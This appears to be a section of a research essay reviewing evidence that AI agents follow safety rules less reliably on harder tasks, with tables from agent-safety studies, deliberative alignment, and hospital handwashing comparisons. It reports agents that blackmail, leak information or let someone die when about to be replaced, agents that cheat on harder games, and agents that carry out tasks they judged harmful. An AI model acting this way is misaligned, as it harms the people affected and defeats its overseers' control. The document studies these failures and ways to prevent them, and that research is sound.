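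The case for carrying the findings over has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models follow rules about their reasoning less often on harder problems.
2. The cause isn't specific to rules about style.
3. The same cause is at work when an agent has to follow a safety rule during a hard task.
4. So models will follow safety rules less often on harder tasks.

The first premise is probably true, although ReasonIF can't separate difficulty from length and nobody has run a clean test on current models. The second premise holds on three of the four accounts. On the fourth, the training-signal account, it holds only for rules that training left out.

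The third premise is the most doubtful, because what makes a task hard to finish may not make it hard to finish safely. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) had seven models plan 12,279 robot tasks, then counted how many models failed each task and how many planned it unsafely. Tasks that required more safety effort were harder to plan safely, by slightly over half a standard deviation, but producing a plan for them, safe or not, was no harder.

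A model can also follow a procedure fairly well while often failing the task. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models procedures to follow with simple tools, such as calling one tool for each even number in a list and another for each odd one. The tasks had five levels of difficulty and needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. Averaged over all five levels, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 out of 1 for compliance but got only 43% of the answers right. These averages don't show whether compliance fell on the harder tasks. The procedure also led to the right answer, whereas a safety rule that blocks a shortcut makes success harder.

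### Rules that developers train

The main objection to the argument is that safety rules are trained in directly and carry more weight than a user's request about format. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. For prompts related to safety, one model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how safe it is, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

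reward = helpfulness × safety

A clearly unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is. In the earlier example of eight attempts at a hard problem, rewarding success alone gave the attempts that followed the rule an average advantage of −0.50. With the product as the reward, only the one attempt that is both safe and successful earns anything, and the average advantage of the rule-following attempts rises to +0.38. A clear refusal that offers useful alternatives also counts as helpful, so the model can earn some reward even when it has no safe way to do what the user asked.

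This is a strong reply for the rules it covers, which are content policies in categories such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy. But when a company tells its agent never to edit the test file or exceed a spending limit, it is adding a sentence to a prompt, as a user does with a rule about commas. The agent's developer may have trained it to respect such instructions in general, though probably not on that specific rule.

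Training on conversations may also protect less well when a model works as an agent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that two models working as agents passed about 46% and 23% of safety tests in a joint testing exercise. The best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the agents often misused their tools, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

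The objection therefore works against generalizing directly from rules about commas to a developer's own content rules. It is much weaker against generalizing to rules that an operator writes into a prompt, which include most of the prohibitions that the agents described in the previous section broke.

### What each account predicts

"Higher stakes" can mean that breaking the rule would do more harm or that failing the task would. The table uses the first meaning.

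| Account | Which safety rules should fail first | Should higher stakes help? | Which remedy should work | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Prohibitions stated once at the start of a long task | No, unless the prompt also repeats the rule | Restating the rule during the task, or splitting the task up | Agents break the rule more on hard tasks even when the text and number of steps are the same |
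| Capacity | Rules that take work to apply, such as keeping a running total under a limit | Only at the expense of the task | Giving part of the work to another program or model | Extra work of the same length leaves both the rule and the task unharmed |
| Priority | Rules that block the easiest way to succeed | Yes | Stating that the rule comes first, and accepting an honest report of failure | Agents break rules that cost them nothing as often as rules that cost them success |
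| Training signal | Rules unlike any that training rewarded | Only if training taught the model to respond to stakes | Rewarding the rule on tasks like the real ones | Rules that training rewarded fail as often as rules it ignored |

Refusals fit poorly with the simple version of the length account, which predicts that they become rarer in long contexts because safety training fades as text builds up. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found changes in both directions when agents received harmful requests in contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%. Models in the study also got much worse at harmless tasks, so long contexts may disrupt behaviour in general rather than weakening one rule. Prohibitions in the prompt fit the account better, since Gamage found that some of them weakened as conversations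 grew.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, come closer to testing capacity. They gave eight models 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones to carry out with simulated tools. In one condition, the agent had to choose the right tool for each step. In the other, the researchers named the tool and the agent only had to fill in the details. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the models refused.

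| Model | Harmful, agent chooses tools | Harmful, tools named | Harmless, agent chooses tools | Harmless, tools named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 91.5 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0 | 95.2 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5 | 78.1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4 | 93.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2 | 70.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 3.3 | 0 |

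All eight models refused more harmful tasks when they had less planning to do. For GPT-5-Mini, part of the rise looks like general caution, because it also refused many more harmless tasks. General caution can't explain the results for the two Qwen models in the table, which refused no more harmless tasks than before.

A failure to recognize the harm can't easily explain the low refusal rates either. When Ma and colleagues asked the models before a task whether it might be harmful, the models' probability estimates were above 99%. This resembles goal neglect in people. But naming the tools changes more than the amount of planning. A list that includes a port scanner may make a harmful plan easier to recognize, and an agent that doesn't need to search for tools also has less text between the request and its decision.

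Ma and colleagues also varied the number of steps in the tasks, with no consistent effect. Several models refused more of the longest tasks than the shortest. The researchers think these agents couldn't carry out the long plans and that the failures counted as refusals. If so, an agent can look safer on hard tasks merely because it is less competent at them.

The best evidence for the priority account is still Ozer and Nti's experiment, where cheating stopped once the prompt ranked the requirements and allowed an honest report. Experiments that trained models directly on safety rules, especially those on deliberative alignment, support the training-signal account.

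### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment is a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced it for the company's o-series of reasoning models. The training has four steps:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety rules into the prompt and have a model respond to safety-related requests, so that its reasoning refers to the rules. Another model, which can also see the rules, filters out bad examples.
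3. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model has to learn what the rules are as well as how to apply them.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward from a model that can see the rules.

OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and XSTest measures how often models refuse harmless requests. On the two tests together, o1 did better than the other three models.

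These tests differ in how well they disguise a harmful request, which isn't the same as how hard the task is. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare easy and hard tasks. In its one worked example, a user asks in a simple letter code for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, considers the policy and refuses. It follows the rule while also decoding the message, but the decoding is easy. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also points out that the results concern only whether a model follows OpenAI's content policy, and that people had designed the jailbreaks for models without this training.

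Deliberative alignment makes safety depend partly on the reasoning trace, which is a potential weakness if reasoning about a hard task crowds out reasoning about the rules. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *SIGMA*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on conversations about ethical dilemmas, using a written set of principles, and then tested it as an agent. One test, Agentic Misalignment, measures how often an email agent that is about to be replaced commits blackmail, leaks information or lets someone die.

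Before training, the model did so in 79.1% of runs. Fine-tuning with deliberative alignment lowered this to 11.6%, and Zhang and colleagues' method, SIGMA, lowered it to 3.8%. Both methods trained the model only on single exchanges, so these drops are good evidence that rules trained in conversation can carry over to actions. The researchers then switched off the model's thinking. AgentHarm, the other test in the table, scores how far an agent carries out harmful requests and how well it completes harmless ones.

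| Model | Thinking | Agentic Misalignment | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | On | 79.1 | 22.6 | 76.6 |
| Before training | Off | 84.0 | 22.4 | 77.9 |
| After SIGMA fine-tuning | On | 3.8 | 14.8 | 76.7 |
| After SIGMA fine-tuning | Off | 38.4 | 9.5 | 66.4 |

When the trained model acted without thinking, it misbehaved ten times as often in the email test, though still less than half as often as before training. On AgentHarm, it did less harm but also completed fewer harmless tasks. Much, but not all, of what the training taught evidently depended on reasoning.

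Switching off thinking is more drastic than giving a model a hard problem. The main results also don't compare easy and hard tasks, so they can't show whether the trained habit erodes as tasks get harder. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same temptation to break the rules during easy and hard tasks, then counting how often it considers the rules in its trace and how often it breaks them.

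GPT-5's results in Ma and colleagues' experiment may be the closest available test of difficulty, since GPT-5's safety training builds on deliberative alignment. Its refusal rate for harmful tasks fell by 14 percentage points when it had to choose its own tools, which suggests some erosion. But its refusal rate for harmless tasks also fell, by 10 points.

In smaller models, the training can also leave some earlier behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the safety reasoning of other models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that had drawn an unsafe response the first time drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe responses were also closer to what the model would have written before the training. A model can therefore learn a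 rule and still revert at random to its earlier behaviour, so testing each prompt only once is unreliable.

### Handwashing and checklists

Hospitals offer a large natural comparison because staff must clean their hands many times a day while doing something more urgent. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off from Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) studied 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, who had more than 13.7 million occasions to clean their hands. Radio badges and sensors on the dispensers recorded whether caregivers did so on entering and leaving a patient's room, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*. The caregivers knew about both the rule and the monitoring.

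Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, and by more when the work was intense. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary of the study, reports average compliance of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. Compliance recovered after time off, and recovered more after longer breaks.

The length account's simplest mechanism can't produce this decline. A longer trace has more chances to include a comma, so it is less likely to avoid commas entirely. But compliance here is counted separately for each occasion, so having more occasions doesn't by itself lower the rate. Dai and colleagues had expected a decline because tired people neglect tasks that seem secondary. Language models don't get tired, so only the neglect of secondary tasks has a clear parallel in them.

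Other hospital studies measured workload more directly. *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* covered 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene in intensive care. Compliance stayed level until staff faced about 30 occasions an hour, then fell. The fall may reflect a capacity limit, or staff may have run out of time, since 30 an hour leaves two minutes for each occasion and the care that goes with it. In *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments*, which covered 12,736 occasions, a 10% rise in occupancy went with a 1.3% fall in compliance, before adjustment for other differences between the days.

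Priority seems to matter too. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, observers recorded 712 occasions for hand cleaning in four intensive care units. Staff cleaned their hands 61.7% of the time when doing so protected them and 42.5% when it protected the patient. Cleaning takes the same effort in both cases, but the occasions that protect staff usually come after contact with a patient, when their hands may feel dirty, so the difference might not reflect how much they value each outcome.

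Checklists address a different problem, remembering each step when it is due. The best evidence for hard conditions comes from an experiment by Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in which 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, some with a checklist and some without. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one. They were skilled and already knew most of the steps, so a reminder at the point of use can help even people who know what to do.

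In real hospitals, the results are less consistent. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist in eight hospitals and saw deaths fall from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. But when Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 hospitals in Ontario before and after they adopted such checklists, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain. Because both studies were before-and-after comparisons, other changes could have affected the results. Hospitals can also officially adopt a checklist without staff using it carefully.

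### Making a rule hold on hard tasks

**A safety rule should be tested at the difficulty where it must hold.** Results from easy tasks aren't a safe guide to hard ones, since most agents in Roth and colleagues' games cheated more as the games got harder. The effect of difficulty isn't always predictable either. On a set of general assistant tasks, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that some agents became steadily more consistent as tasks got harder, while others became less consistent. Their robustness to small changes in the task had no clear relation to difficulty.

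Such a test needs many runs. If an agent never breaks a rule in n independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a violation at the hardest difficulty level that matters. Counting refusals, failed attempts and violations separately also helps testers avoid mistaking an incompetent agent for a safe one.

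The evidence for training the rule on hard tasks is indirect. SIGMA kept a pair of training tasks only if the model failed at least one of them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the whole checking process, the rate of misbehaviour in the email test after reinforcement learning rose from 9.0% to 20.3%. The process included other checks, so the increase may not be due to losing the difficulty filter. "Difficult" also referred to hard ethical judgements rather than hard work.

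Training on easy tasks can improve both compliance and accuracy considerably. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small Qwen model on tasks with three to seven tool calls, and half of the reward depended on following the procedure. On the full benchmark, with up to 50 calls, its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its accuracy from 13% to 57%. But it still failed every task with branches inside nested loops. Hard tasks are probably most useful where the easy ones leave out something that matters, such as a conflict between following the rule and succeeding at the task. The edit-based training on ReasonIF's rules left out hard problems of this kind.

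Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, give a reason to expect gaps even after good training. They compare how sharply the right behaviour can change between similar tasks:

sensitivity = largest possible value of (change in the right behaviour / change in the task)

A drone can normally take nearly the same path to two neighbouring points, but if it must avoid a danger zone, the safe path to one point may pass left of the zone and the safe path to the other may pass right. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of control systems, safety requirements often make the correct behaviour more sensitive to small changes in the task, and so harder to learn from examples. In experiments with a simulated drone and a small language model, agents copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but copied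 the safe teacher less well on new ones. More training on a fixed set of hard tasks may therefore not be enough to make an agent follow safety rules on new tasks.

**Restating the rule near the point of use can raise compliance.** When Fu and colleagues repeated the rules, compliance rose but there were fewer correct answers. Another option is to warn the model only when it breaks a rule. Elkoussy and Perez had a program block any tool call that broke the procedure and warn the model, though the call went through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose in five of seven models, and the average score went from 0.76 to 0.85. Two models that already followed the procedure well got slightly worse. Dai and colleagues suggest reminding hospital staff towards the end of a shift, but they didn't test it.

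Safety checks need to cover an agent's actions as well as its reasoning, because an agent can reason correctly about a rule and still break it. Ma and colleagues' models, for example, carried out tasks they had rated as harmful. A correct answer doesn't show that an agent followed the rules either. In Elkoussy and Perez's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its steps.

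A separate program can check each action against a rule, whether or not the model still follows it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that nears an obstacle tens of thousands of tokens after receiving its instructions. Its software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before the arm moves. This works for rules a program can test, such as a distance or a spending limit. A rule against misleading a customer would still need a person or another model to judge each case.

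The response to a violation also matters. When Elkoussy and Perez ended a run after three violations of the same rule, four of the seven models did worse than with no enforcement or with warnings alone, because they had no chance to recover. They also point out that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can cause harm, so the check should come before any step that can't be undone.
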